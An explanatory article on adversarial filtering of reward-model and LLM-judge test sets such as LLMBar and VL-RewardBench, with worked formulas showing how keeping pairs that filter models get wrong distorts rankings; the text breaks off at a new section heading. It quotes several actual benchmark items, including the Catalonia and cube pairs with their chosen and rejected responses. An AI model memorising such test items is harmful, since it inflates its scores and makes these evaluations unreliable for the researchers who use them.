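# Adversarial filtering of reward model test items: how keeping the pairs that models get wrong affects rankings and apparent progress

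## Reward model tests and the reason for filtering them

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that steers a language model toward answers people like. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. Developers copy the language model they want to improve and train the copy on pairs of responses that people have compared, until it predicts which response a person would prefer. An optimiser then changes the original model so that its responses earn higher scores from the copy. If the reward model overrates long answers, the chatbot's answers become longer.

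The training rests on a formula from the 1950s, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

The predicted probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training raises the score of the response that human annotators picked relative to the other.

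An LLM judge, sometimes called an LLM evaluator, does a similar job without the special training. It is a general language model prompted to choose the better of two responses, and researchers use it as a cheap substitute for human raters. Its accuracy depends a good deal on the prompt. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) count each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge. On the harder part of their test, GPT-4 scored 73.1% with a bare prompt and 82.8% with their best one.

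### Test pairs and pair accuracy

To evaluate a reward model or a judge, researchers need comparisons with a known answer. Each test pair has a prompt, a chosen response that the test's creators labelled better, and a rejected response that they labelled worse.

LLMBar, the test that Zeng and colleagues built, contains 419 such pairs. In one of them, the prompt asks what happened on 1 October 2017 in Catalonia. The chosen response is a single sentence, "There was an independence referendum." The rejected response uses three long sentences to place Catalonia in the northeast of Spain, praise its language, culture and economic weight, and describe an independence movement that has caused political tension. It never mentions a vote, so it doesn't answer the question.

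The rejected response has superficial quality, meaning length, polish, tone or formatting that makes a response look better without making it more correct. Zeng and colleagues wrote the pair by hand and expected the extra detail to distract judges. They had reason to, since earlier work cited by Lambert and colleagues found a strong correlation between a response's length and its reward. Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar because they worried that developers who rely on judges with this weakness would end up with models that sound like good assistants but don't do what users ask.

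To score a reward model on such a pair, the tester feeds it the prompt with the chosen response, then the prompt with the rejected response, and counts a win if the chosen response gets the higher score. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs that end in a win, and guessing gives 50%. Tests that set one chosen response against three rejected ones, as RewardBench 2 does, have a chance level of 25%. Many LLM judges favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes last, so Zeng and colleagues query each judge twice, with the order swapped, and average the results. Falcon-180B-Chat, an open model, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 12% of the pairs when its prompt asked for reasoning first.

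A reward model can score below 50%, the level expected from guessing. Zeng and colleagues tested a reward model from AlpacaFarm, a research toolkit for methods that learn from human feedback, that was trained on data from human annotators. It scored 70.0% on LLMBar's ordinary pairs and 38.0% on the pairs with misleading rejected responses. The second score is worse than guessing, which means the model was responding to something in the text that was associated with the rejected responses.

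### Saturation

A test is useful as long as it separates better models from worse ones. Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, the first widely used test for reward models, with 2,985 pairs in its four main sections. One section, Chat, includes easy comparisons, such as a response from GPT-4 Turbo against one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Eighteen of the top twenty open models in their results scored above 90% on Chat. The same twenty scored between 47.1% and 76.8% on another section, Chat Hard, which has 456 pairs, 419 of them from LLMBar.

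The rest of RewardBench soon became easy for the strongest reward models. By May 2025 the best of them had passed 95%, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, chose to judge such models on another test, RM-Bench, where the best existing model scored 70.1%. They also objected that in RewardBench's maths pairs the chosen responses put the final answer in a typeset box, while the rejected ones put it after a heading, so a model could pick the right response by its layout and ignore the maths. The experiments in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still include RewardBench, with Chat Hard among its sections, alongside its successor.

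RewardBench became saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest observed on it. They examined 60 text benchmarks for language models and found nearly half of them saturated, with older ones saturated more often. They call it stagnation when scores bunch together well below the ceiling, and say that a better generation of models may then spread the scores out again.

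Scores near the ceiling are a poor guide to which model is better. The standard error of an accuracy s on n pairs is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n), so a model that scores 95% on a section of 456 pairs has a standard error of about one point. If two such models are treated as independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and one must lead the other by nearly three points to pass the usual 95% confidence threshold. Both are only five points from a perfect score. Akhtar and colleagues apply a stricter version of this calculation, in which they shrink n so that very large tests do not look precise merely because of their size.

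There is also some evidence that the small differences left at the top of RewardBench rank models in the wrong order. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation, among top models, between a reward model's RewardBench score and the quality of the chatbot trained with it. The paper introduces a rival test, so its researchers were looking for such a gap, and the finding covers only the leading models. Still, a developer who chose the top reward model on the leaderboard could have ended up with a worse chatbot than a lower-ranked one would have produced.

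Test developers look for harder items, but writing them is slow, and it is difficult to know in advance what a strong model will get wrong. Anyone can get that information with almost no effort by running existing models and seeing where they fail.

### What adversarial filtering is

Adversarial filtering means keeping the test items that one or more existing models get wrong and discarding the items they get right. The starting items are the candidate pool, the models whose mistakes decide what stays are the filter models, and the surviving items are the kept set, which becomes the test. In LLMBar, the filter models were judges built on ChatGPT. If a pool contains a few hundred hard pairs among thousands of easy ones, the filter will find many of them, even if nobody knows what makes them hard.

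People often call any test item designed to mislead a model "adversarial", even if nobody checked how models do on it before including it in the test. For example, one section of RewardBench 2 uses LLMBar's method of taking the rejected response from a slightly altered prompt, but does not filter the responses. Such items may turn out hard or easy, but the scores are easier to interpret because no particular model's mistakes shaped the selection.

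Removing items with doubtful labels also differs from adversarial filtering, though it too shrinks the pool. LLMBar drew one part of its test set from existing preference data and discarded pairs with no objectively better response. In one discarded pair, the prompt asked for a yes-or-no question, and the existing label preferred a question about whether somebody had had lunch to one about whether they had attended the meeting. After this cleaning, and the same checks on the misleading pairs, two experts who had not curated the data agreed on 94% of a sample, compared with 66% and 63% agreement between annotators in two earlier datasets. Wang and colleagues clean their training data more mechanically. They collect three to five human ratings per pair, keep the three closest together, and drop the pair if those three differ by more than two steps on the scale.

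Label cleaning removes pairs because of human disagreement, while adversarial filtering keeps pairs that a model gets wrong. Test builders often do both in sequence. Zeng and colleagues, for example, checked by hand the pairs that survived their filter. Readers can therefore easily confuse the two when a paper describes its "filtering".

Data collection with a model in the loop is more closely related to filtering. People write items while a live model answers them, and they earn a reward when it fails. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two methods in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Collecting items this way doesn't involve filtering a pool, but the finished test depends on one model's weaknesses, just as a filtered test does.

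### From sentence endings to reward models

The term "adversarial filtering" comes from work on common sense. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test of 113,000 multiple-choice questions built from video captions. Each question gives the start of a scene, such as a woman taking a seat at a piano on stage, and four possible continuations, of which one is right (she nervously sets her fingers on the keys). In earlier datasets of this kind, the people who wrote the wrong answers left stylistic traces in them, and a shallow model could score well by spotting the traces without understanding the scene.

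Zellers and colleagues addressed the flaw with an iterative procedure. A language model wrote 1,023 candidate endings for each scene, and nine at a time served as the wrong answers. In each round, the researchers split the data at random, trained a set of classifiers on 80% of it, and tested them on the other 20%. When a classifier easily told a wrong ending from the real one, they replaced the wrong ending with another that the classifier rated higher. They repeated this until the classifiers' accuracy had fallen from around 60% to near chance, and then had crowd workers check the results. The classifiers were deliberately simple, using features such as length and word choice, because the aim was to remove stylistic clues, and the test's difficulty was partly a by-product. Humans scored 88% on the finished test, while the best models of the time scored under 60%.

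SWAG stayed difficult for only months. BERT, a language model that Google released later in 2018, passed 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) gave BERT only the endings, without the opening of each scene, and its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. BERT had largely learned to tell machine-written endings from human ones, using clues that the crude classifiers used to filter SWAG had missed.

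Zellers and colleagues responded by rebuilding the test with stronger models, using OpenAI's GPT to write the wrong endings and the larger version of BERT to do the filtering. Humans scored 95.6% on the resulting 70,000 questions. The best model, at 47.3%, was BERT-Large, the same model used as the filter. The researchers had trained it afresh on the finished questions, and testing a reward model does not involve this step. They concluded that benchmarks should "co-evolve" with models, so that when a model solves one, researchers build the next in the same format, with the newest models as the filter.

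LLMBar applies adversarial filtering to reward models and judges, but it differs from SWAG in ways that affect how to read its scores. SWAG's filter replaced wrong answers and kept the question, whereas a filter on test pairs discards the whole pair. SWAG filtered with throwaway classifiers that nobody wanted to rank. LLMBar used ChatGPT, which many researchers were already using as a judge and which appears in LLMBar's own results. The purpose also changed, from removing clues that make a test too easy to finding items that make it hard.

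In *HellaSwag*, BERT-Large scored 63% on questions from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, when the smaller BERT-Base had filtered them, and about 41% when BERT-Large had filtered them itself. Both scores were measured before any human checking of the questions. Part of the gap may arise because a stronger filter finds questions that are harder for every model, and part may be specific to BERT-Large, whose mistakes selected the questions. The scores alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

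Readers of a leaderboard built on filtered items therefore need to know which models the filter disadvantages. It may disadvantage all models equally, or mainly the models used for filtering and their close relatives. In the second case, the ranking depends partly on which models happened to be available for filtering. Phang and colleagues warn that a test aimed at one model may be "unduly challenging for one class of models but not others". Later score increases are also hard to interpret. A model released after the test had no part in choosing the items, so its lead over the filter models may come partly from real improvement and partly from not having had its own mistakes selected for the test.

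## How a filter selects the pairs that models get wrong

How much a filter disadvantages particular models depends on its rule, and these rules vary considerably. LLMBar's filter was a vote among four judges that all ran on ChatGPT. For most of its pairs, *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, kept a pair only if all four small models used as filters misjudged it. AFLite, an algorithm from research on language understanding, trains simple classifiers on the filter model's internal representations of the items and removes the items that those classifiers predict easily, without collecting any answers from the filter model.

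### Where LLMBar's candidates came from

LLMBar has 100 ordinary pairs, which Zeng and colleagues cleaned by hand without consulting any model, and 319 adversarial pairs. For the adversarial pairs, they sampled instructions from three public collections, Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT. Each instruction needed one response that followed it and another that looked better but didn't follow it. They produced candidate responses by four methods, and each part of the adversarial set is named after one of them.

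Neighbor, the largest part with 134 pairs, borrows its misleading responses from similar instructions. For an instruction I in a collection D, the researchers looked up a related instruction I′ with the formula

I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), over all I″ in D with sim(I, I″) < ε

The function sim measures how close two instructions are in meaning. The INSTRUCTOR model turns each instruction into a vector, and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. "Argmax" picks the instruction most similar to I, and the ceiling ε rules out any that are too close. Without the ceiling, the search would often return a paraphrase of I, and a good answer to a paraphrase is also a good answer to I.

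The researchers then had a weak model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, answer I, and used its answer as the chosen response. The rejected response was the collection's existing answer to I′, written by an older OpenAI model (text-davinci-003) in Alpaca, by a person in OpenAssistant, and by ChatGPT in ShareGPT. Because these writers are more skilled than the weak model, the rejected response tends to be more fluent and detailed, but it answers a different question. The label comes only from this construction, since nobody has compared the two responses at this stage.

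GPTInst (92 pairs) uses GPT-4 in place of the search. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a new instruction whose correct answer would look like a correct answer to the original without being one. ChatGPT's answer to the new instruction became the rejected response. For example, one original instruction asks what "smaller fish to fry" means. GPT-4 changed "smaller" to "bigger", so the rejected response clearly explains the familiar idiom, which the user hadn't asked about.

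GPT-4 usually replaced a phrase or two with related ones, so these pairs are less varied than the Neighbor pairs. Some of the changes were very small. For example, GPT-4 turned a question about why people feel remorse over immoral actions into one about why they feel guilt over unethical behaviour, and an answer to one would also answer the other. ChatGPT was even worse at writing new instructions and failed in almost every case.

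For GPTOut (47 pairs), the researchers dropped the second instruction and told GPT-4 to write a response that seems correct but doesn't help. Most of its attempts were correct or obviously useless. For an instruction to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, for example, it wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction, and the researchers threw the pair out. Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage as a judge on these pairs because it wrote the rejected responses.

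The researchers wrote the 46 Manual pairs themselves, drawing on what they had learned from the other methods. The Catalonia pair is one of them. In another, a user wants a detailed plan for a project for a national high-school science competition. The chosen response is a plan for an eco-friendly alternative to plastic water bottles. The rejected one is a plan for a home-made time machine, but it has a more polished tone and better formatting.

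### Eight votes from one model

Zeng and colleagues then showed each candidate pair to four AlpacaFarm judges, all built on ChatGPT. Each judge voted twice, once for each order of the answers, which gave eight votes per pair. The researchers discarded a pair if five or more votes went to the intended answer and kept the rest.

A 4–4 tie therefore counts as a failure, and ties can arise in two ways. Two of the judges may be right in both orders while the other two are wrong in both, which is a fair sign that the pair is hard. Or all four judges may favour whichever response comes first. Each then gives one right vote and one wrong vote whatever the responses contain, and the pair stays even if it is easy. So the rule keeps pairs that ChatGPT gets wrong and pairs on which its verdict depends on the order of the responses.

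After the vote, Zeng and colleagues checked the surviving pairs by hand, removing some and rewriting others. They treated LLMBar's ordinary part the same way, and for one pair there they rewrote both the instruction and a response. The original instruction was to "invert" the sentence "The trees were covered with snow." One response negated the sentence, and the other said the snow was covered with trees. The researchers reworded the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion, found that neither response now followed it, and changed the second one to "Covered with snow were the trees."

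### The cube

One Neighbor pair shows the procedure and a weakness in it. The instruction from Alpaca was to calculate the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The search returned a similar but more general instruction, which asked how to calculate the surface area of a cube. LLaMA answered the original instruction with only "144", which became the chosen response even though the correct area is 96. The rejected response was Alpaca's answer to the general instruction. It explains the method in two sentences and gives the formula 6s², but never calculates the area for a side of 4.

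This pair survived the vote, so at most four of the eight ChatGPT votes went to "144". When the researchers checked the pair by hand, they found that the surface area is 6 × 4² = 96 and changed the chosen response from "144" to "96". In the finished pair, the chosen response is a correct number with no explanation, and the rejected response is a fluent formula that stops before giving the answer.

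The finished pair is a reasonable test item, but the judges voted on an earlier version that paired a wrong number with a correct formula. Preferring the formula was defensible, but the filter recorded it as a failure because the label was wrong at that point. Such cases are likely in Neighbor because a weak model writes the responses labeled as better. The hand correction fixed the label only after the vote, so the vote is no evidence that ChatGPT's judges would have failed on "96".

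### VL-RewardBench and its four small models

Li and colleagues built VL-RewardBench for vision-language models that act as judges. Each pair has an image, a question about it and two responses. The benchmark contains 1,250 pairs, of which 932 went through an error-based filter.

The candidates for those 932 pairs came from five existing collections of preference data. Two contain general questions about images. VLFeedback supplied 681 pairs, and WildVision, which gathers the preferences of people using an online demo, supplied 6,484 English ones. The other three, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, concern hallucination, where a response describes something the image does not show. POVID's rejected responses, for example, are accurate descriptions with errors added. Unlike LLMBar's candidates, these pairs already had labels, which came from people, an AI annotator or the way the data was made.

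The filter models were LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, each in a version with about 7 billion parameters. Each model judged each pair three times, with the order of the responses randomised, and the majority verdict was taken as its answer. A pair stayed only if all four models' answers were wrong. This left 3,785 pairs before any person had looked at them.

Li and colleagues chose small models because they expected a test made of pairs that the best current models get wrong to become outdated quickly and to reflect those models' quirks. They argued that if several small models all fail on a pair, the cause is more likely to be a limitation that vision-language models share. Larger models also did poorly on the kept pairs, which partly supports this argument. But three of the four filter models belong to the LLaVA series, so some of the shared failures could be typical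 of that series. The fourth, Qwen2-VL-7B, is also among the 16 models that the benchmark ranks.

Three of the researchers then checked the 3,785 pairs, and two more reviewed those that remained. They removed a pair if its label was wrong, both responses were incorrect, both were correct and differed only in style, the image was poor, or the question needed more than graduate-level expertise. This left 932 pairs, about one in four. Of the 7,165 candidates with general questions that had entered the vote, 183 passed both the vote and the human check.

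During this human check, the annotators recorded the type of mistake in each pair with a clear label. Of 895 tagged pairs, 531 concern whether an object is present in the image, and 184 concern recognition, such as reading text or identifying a scene. Smaller groups concern counting or attributes such as colour. Each pair took about 65 seconds, so a single pass over all 3,785 takes roughly 68 hours. The vote kept the workload manageable, because nobody had to annotate the pairs that the small models got right.

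VL-RewardBench's remaining 318 pairs come from two existing tests of reasoning about images, MMMU-Pro and MathVerse, which include correct answers but no pairs of responses. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the questions, and paired responses only if their lengths differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o drafted a label for each of the resulting 1,204 pairs, and people checked the drafts. Li and colleagues did not select these pairs by whether models got them wrong, though GPT-4o was later tested on labels it had drafted. The overall score on VL-RewardBench therefore mixes filtered and unfiltered items. Li and colleagues recommend averaging the scores for the three categories, mainly because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the total.

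### AFLite and the predictability score

LLMBar and VL-RewardBench both rely on the answers that filter models give. AFLite instead looks for items that are easy to predict from a model's representations, the vectors that the model computes for each input before producing an answer. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020) sets out the theory behind AFLite. Like SWAG's filtering, AFLite is meant to remove accidental clues to the right answer, including clues that no researcher had noticed.

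They defined the representation bias of a set S of labelled items, R(S), as the expected accuracy of a simple classifier over many random splits of S. For each split, they train the classifier on one part, using only the representations, and test it on the rest. The aim is to find the subset of at least n items with the lowest representation bias.

Checking every subset is impossible, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the data. Le Bras and colleagues got round this by rewriting R(S) as an average over individual items:

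R(S) = (1/|S|) × the sum of p(i) over all items i in S

Here p(i) is the predictability score of item i, the share of classifiers that predict its label correctly when item i is outside their training data. An item with a high p(i) pulls the average up, so the natural way to lower R(S) is to remove the items with the highest scores. This is only an approximation. Once some items are gone, the classifiers have different data to learn from and the scores of the others change, so AFLite works in rounds:

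1. Fine-tune the filter model on a small sample of the data, set that sample aside, and compute the model's representation of every other item.
2. Split the items at random, train a linear classifier on one part, and record its predictions for the other part. Do this m times with different splits.
3. For each item, divide the number of correct predictions by the number of predictions made. This is its predictability score.
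4. Remove the k items with the highest scores, leaving in any that score below a threshold τ.
5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than k items reach the threshold, or when no more than n items are left.

Le Bras and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with a known shortcut. The items were points in concentric circles, labelled by circle, so a straight line could not separate the classes. They then added features that gave away the class for 75% of the points, which let a linear classifier solve the task. AFLite greatly reduced the number of these points. As a good filter should, it made the task hard again for the linear classifier, which needed the shortcut, but left it solvable for a classifier that could draw curved boundaries.

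On real data, nobody knows which items contain a shortcut. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. AFLite cut the SNLI training set from about 550,000 items to 182,000.

### AFLite on test data

Le Bras and colleagues filtered a dataset before dividing it into training and test items, so the filter changed both. Phang and colleagues adapted the algorithm to study the effect of filtering the test items alone. They trained the classifiers only on training items and used the same classifiers to score the test items in each round. They still removed at most k training items per round, but removed every test item that reached the threshold.

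Phang and colleagues used 64 random splits per round and a threshold of 0.75, so the algorithm removes a test item if at least 48 of the 64 classifiers predict it correctly. An item that 60 classifiers predict correctly in the first round scores 0.94 and is removed. An item that 45 predict correctly scores 0.70 and stays for the moment, even though most classifiers were right about it. The algorithm then removes up to 10,000 of the most predictable training items (500 for the smaller datasets) and trains 64 new classifiers on what remains. If the second item was predictable only because it resembled those training items, its score falls further and it stays in the test. If at least 48 of the new classifiers predict it correctly, it is removed in that round.

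Phang and colleagues ran the procedure on four datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the source of representations. They repeated each run three times, with different samples for fine-tuning the filter model, because the result could depend on the sample. In most cases the first round removed more than half of the test items, and filtering with stronger models tended to remove more.

AFLite also needs a large training set in the same format as the test, and Phang and colleagues chose their datasets partly for this reason. A small, hand-checked test of judges rarely comes with thousands of matching labelled pairs for training classifiers. This is probably one reason LLMBar and VL-RewardBench use votes, which need no training data.

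### How strict the rules are

The three filters compare as follows.

| | LLMBar, adversarial part | VL-RewardBench, filtered part | AFLite as Phang and colleagues used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who filters | Four judges, all built on ChatGPT | Four vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters | 64 linear classifiers per round, all using one model's representations |
| An item stays if | At most four of eight votes are right | All four models are wrong by majority of three votes | Fewer than 48 classifiers are right in every round |
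| What people do next | Check, discard and rewrite | Check and discard | Nothing |
| Items left | 319 | 932, from 3,785 after the vote | Varies with the dataset and filter model |

VL-RewardBench's rule is far stricter than LLMBar's. If the filter models guessed on every pair, LLMBar's rule would keep a pair when at most four of eight guesses were right, which happens 64% of the time. VL-RewardBench's rule would keep a pair only when all four models were wrong, which happens 6% of the time if each is wrong half the time. If each vote were instead right 80% of the time, independently of the others, LLMBar's rule would keep about 6% of pairs and VL-RewardBench's about one in 10,000.

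Real votes are not independent, especially when all eight come from ChatGPT, but the calculation still shows how the strict rule's effect depends on the filter models' accuracy. If the filter models are decent judges, pairs that all four get wrong by accident are very rare, so the survivors must share something that misleads the models or have a wrong label. If the models are barely better than guessing, a noticeable share of the pool gets through by chance. Models with 7 billion parameters are not strong judges of images, so VL-RewardBench's 3,785 pairs may well include both kinds of survivors.

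After Li and colleagues discarded pairs, those that remained were still ones the small models had failed on. When Zeng and colleagues rewrote a response, as with the cube, they improved the item, but the vote had been on the earlier version. AFLite has no human step, so items its classifiers could not predict stay in the test even if their labels are wrong.

### Judge tests of 2025 and 2026

Later tests mostly avoid requiring every filter model to fail. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of LLM judges, uses the loosest rule. It kept the 245 of 2,092 items on which at least one of seven judges gave a wrong verdict. All seven were right on the other 1,847 items (88%), which explains why the researchers wanted a harder set. They counted verdicts with the two answers in only one order, so a single mistake by one judge, or a judge's tendency to favour the first answer, is enough for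 an item to be kept.

The researchers acknowledge that this selection is biased towards items that are difficult for the current judges, so they added 139 items that do not depend on the judges' errors. They took about 288 of the original items and had Gemini 2.5 Pro make each comparison less clear-cut by putting a minor flaw in the better answer and adding one or two true statements to the worse one, while keeping the worse answer's central error. This worked for about half of them. Invented facts appear in 62% of the items selected by judge errors and 28% of the constructed ones. Some of that gap is by design, since the constructed items started from a stratified sample.

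*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), a test of models that produce both text and images, selects pairs on which judges disagree. Nine judges saw each candidate pair in both orders, and the pair was dropped if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, meaning seventeen or more of the eighteen. This was done before any person had labelled the pairs, to avoid paying annotators for easy comparisons, so the rule could not take account of which response was better. It removes pairs that nearly all the judges get right, and also pairs that nearly all of them get wrong, which are the pairs VL-RewardBench's filter was designed to find.

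Hu and colleagues accept that the filter could introduce bias, but argue that the judges are varied, from GPT-5 down to a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, and that the 90% threshold removes only near-trivial cases. This argument is reasonable for pairs that every judge gets right, but it doesn't cover the mistakes that all nine judges share, which the filter also removes. The benchmark also reports results for all nine judges. After the filtering, three annotators rated each of the remaining pairs, about 5,900, and the researchers removed those with wide disagreement or no clear preference. They ended with 1,000 pairs for each of three image-generation tasks. A fourth task, reasoning with images, has 1,000 pairs that did not go through the judges.

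*Agent-RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for AI agents that work with images and text, also avoids the extreme cases. It used three small models to sort pairs into easy, medium and hard, and kept mainly the medium ones, on the grounds that very hard pairs, like very easy ones, make it difficult to tell models apart. In a check on other models, the pairs that were hard for the small models were relatively hard for the others too.

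*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applies the idea to judges that decide whether a chatbot's response to a harmful request is itself harmful. The items are single responses with a human label, and each judge has its own stress test, made up of responses for which at most one of the other judges matched the human label. A judge's own mistakes don't affect which items it gets, but each judge gets a different set, so their scores are not directly comparable. The paper also filters in the opposite direction. For a subset meant to give more reliable measurements, the researchers kept the 41 harmful behaviours on which judges did best, which raised average accuracy from 57% to 70% even though the judges themselves had not improved.

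## Why the filter lowers the scores of the models that built it

Suppose a single filter model, F, judges a pool of 1,000 candidate pairs and gets 200 wrong, and the test builder keeps only those 200. F scored 80% on the pool but scores 0% on the kept set, although F has not changed.

A model that had no part in the filtering may score much lower on the kept pairs or no lower at all, depending on which pairs it gets wrong. For example, models G and H are also each right on 800 of the 1,000 pairs. G makes 100 of its 200 mistakes on pairs that F also gets wrong. H's mistakes are unrelated to F's, so H is wrong on about 20% of the kept pairs, the same rate as on the full set.

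| Invented model | Mistakes in the pool of 1,000 | Mistakes in the kept set of 200 | Score on the pool | Score on the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, the filter model | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0% |
| G, shares half its mistakes with F | 200 | 100 | 80% | 50% |
| H, unrelated to F | 200 | 40 | 80% | 80% |

The three models are equally good on the pool, but their scores on the filtered test span 80 points. Filtering can also rank a better model below a worse one. If a fourth model got 900 pairs right and F also got the other 100 wrong, the fourth model would score 50% on the kept set, well behind H. Phang and colleagues found rank changes like this in real models.

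### The overlap formula

The same reasoning works for any error rates. Let e_F and e_G be the shares of the pool that F and G get wrong. Error overlap needs a number too, and the usual one is φ, the correlation between the two models' mistakes. It is 1 if they fail on exactly the same pairs, 0 if their mistakes are unrelated, and negative if each tends to be right where the other is wrong:

φ = (share of pairs both get wrong − e_F × e_G) / √(e_F(1 − e_F) × e_G(1 − e_G))

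The product e_F × e_G is the share that both would get wrong by coincidence. To find G's error rate on the kept set, solve for the share that both get wrong and divide it by e_F, the share of the pool that the filter keeps. The result is

e_G + φ × √(e_G(1 − e_G)(1 − e_F) / e_F)

In the example, F and G are wrong together on 10% of the pool. If their errors were independent, this would be 4%, so φ is 0.06/0.16 = 0.375. The formula gives 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.5, as in the table. For H, φ is 0, so the second term is zero. For F itself, φ is 1, so the error rate is 100%.

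The second term is the amount the filter adds to G's ordinary error rate. It rises with φ and, for a given φ, with F's accuracy, because an accurate filter model leaves few pairs and a moderate overlap in mistakes covers most of them. If φ stayed at 0.375 and F were wrong on half the pool, G would be wrong on 35% of the kept pairs. If F were wrong on only 5% of the pool, G would be wrong on about 85% of them.

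φ doesn't distinguish between two reasons for failing together. F and G may share a quirk, such as a weakness for long answers, or some pairs may be hard for any model. If difficulty explained all of the overlap, the filter would be doing its job. H is also an idealisation, because real models rarely make unrelated mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random picks.

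This figure can't replace φ in the formula. A test pair has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. The formula depends on how often they get the same pairs wrong. The study is still good evidence that language models make similar mistakes.

### When the verdicts are noisy

So far F has been either right or wrong on each pair, but an LLM judge is less stable. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, points out that a model with random sampling gives a spread of answers when asked the same question repeatedly. For each pair, the judge therefore has a probability p of being right on a single vote.

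If the votes on a pair are independent, the chance that LLMBar's eight-vote rule keeps it is the sum, for k from 0 to 4, of

C(8, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(8 − k)

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose which k votes are right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pool contains 700 pairs the judge finds easy, 200 on which it guesses and 100 that usually mislead it.

| Pairs in the pool | Chance that a vote is right | Chance that the rule keeps the pair | Expected pairs in the kept set |
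|---|---|---|---|
| 700 easy | 90% | 0.5% | 4 |
| 200 guesses | 50% | 64% | 127 |
| 100 misleading | 20% | 99% | 99 |

The judge is right 75% of the time on the whole pool, but only about 38% of the time on a fresh run over the 230 or so kept pairs. So a filter alone can push a competent judge well below the 50% expected from guessing. The misleading pairs make up 10% of the pool and 43% of the kept set, and the filter removes nearly all the easy pairs that would have offset them.

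A filter model can score below chance only if some pairs already mislead it. Without the 100 misleading pairs in the example, the same rule would leave the judge at about 51%. A score below chance doesn't show how common such pairs are, however. On over half of the kept pairs in the example, the judge has no settled preference and the vote happened to be wrong.

### Why correlated votes change the numbers

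Votes from one model depend on one another in two ways, which work in opposite directions.

Judges built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all eight votes always agree and give no more information than one. The rule then keeps 10% of the easy pairs, 50% of the guesses and 80% of the misleading pairs. The kept set has 250 pairs, including 70 easy pairs that the judge happened to get wrong. Real votes fall between this case and full independence, so LLMBar's eight votes probably removed less noise than eight independent votes would have.

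Position bias has the opposite effect. A judge that always picks the first response produces a 4–4 tie, so the rule keeps the pair every time instead of 64% of the time. If the judge did this on all 200 pairs it guesses on, the kept set would grow to about 300 pairs, with a score of about 41%.

Position bias probably affected LLMBar a good deal. With the bare prompt, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT gave the same verdict in both response orders on only 53.9% of the adversarial pairs, averaged across the four parts, while random guessing would give 50%. Zeng and colleagues had set the model's temperature to 0, which removes nearly all random sampling, so the changes in verdict came from the order of the responses.

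### Regression to the mean

Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the models used to filter VL-RewardBench, so its majority verdict was wrong on all 932 filtered pairs when they were selected. When Li and colleagues later tested it alongside other models, it was right on 31.6% of the general pairs and 19.1% of the hallucination pairs, or about 22% of the two groups combined. The weights and the pairs had not changed, but each new verdict was the majority of five runs instead of three, with the order of the responses randomised again.

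This rebound is regression to the mean. A filter that selects a model's failures keeps pairs on which the model is weak and pairs on which it was unlucky. The weakness remains on a second run, but the bad luck mostly does not repeat, so the score rises.

The judge's score rebounds less on a fresh run when the filter uses more votes, because luck plays a smaller part in the selection. In the invented pool of easy, guessed and misleading pairs, the judge cast eight votes per pair. About 31% of its votes on the kept pairs were right when the filter ran, and it scored 38% on a fresh run. With a single vote per pair, it would have gone from 0% to about 52%. Both fresh scores are below the 75% the judge scores on the whole pool, because the filter also keeps pairs that the judge really is bad at.

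A reward model's accuracy would not rebound if nothing changed between the two runs, because the model gives the same text the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. If it was the only model used to filter, it would score 0% again on the kept pairs. The same is roughly true of a judge at temperature 0 with the same prompt and response order.

Rewording a filter model's prompt can raise its score on the filtered test even if the new prompt is no better overall and the model gives stable answers. The test contains only pairs the model got wrong, so any verdict that changes becomes correct. Researchers who tune prompts for a filter model on its own filtered test need to check the gain elsewhere. In LLMBar, the best prompt raised ChatGPT's score on the adversarial pairs from 32.0% to 38.9%. ChatGPT's gain alone would be weak evidence that the prompt helps, but it probably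 does, because GPT-4, which had no part in the filter, gained about ten points from it.

### Which relatives suffer

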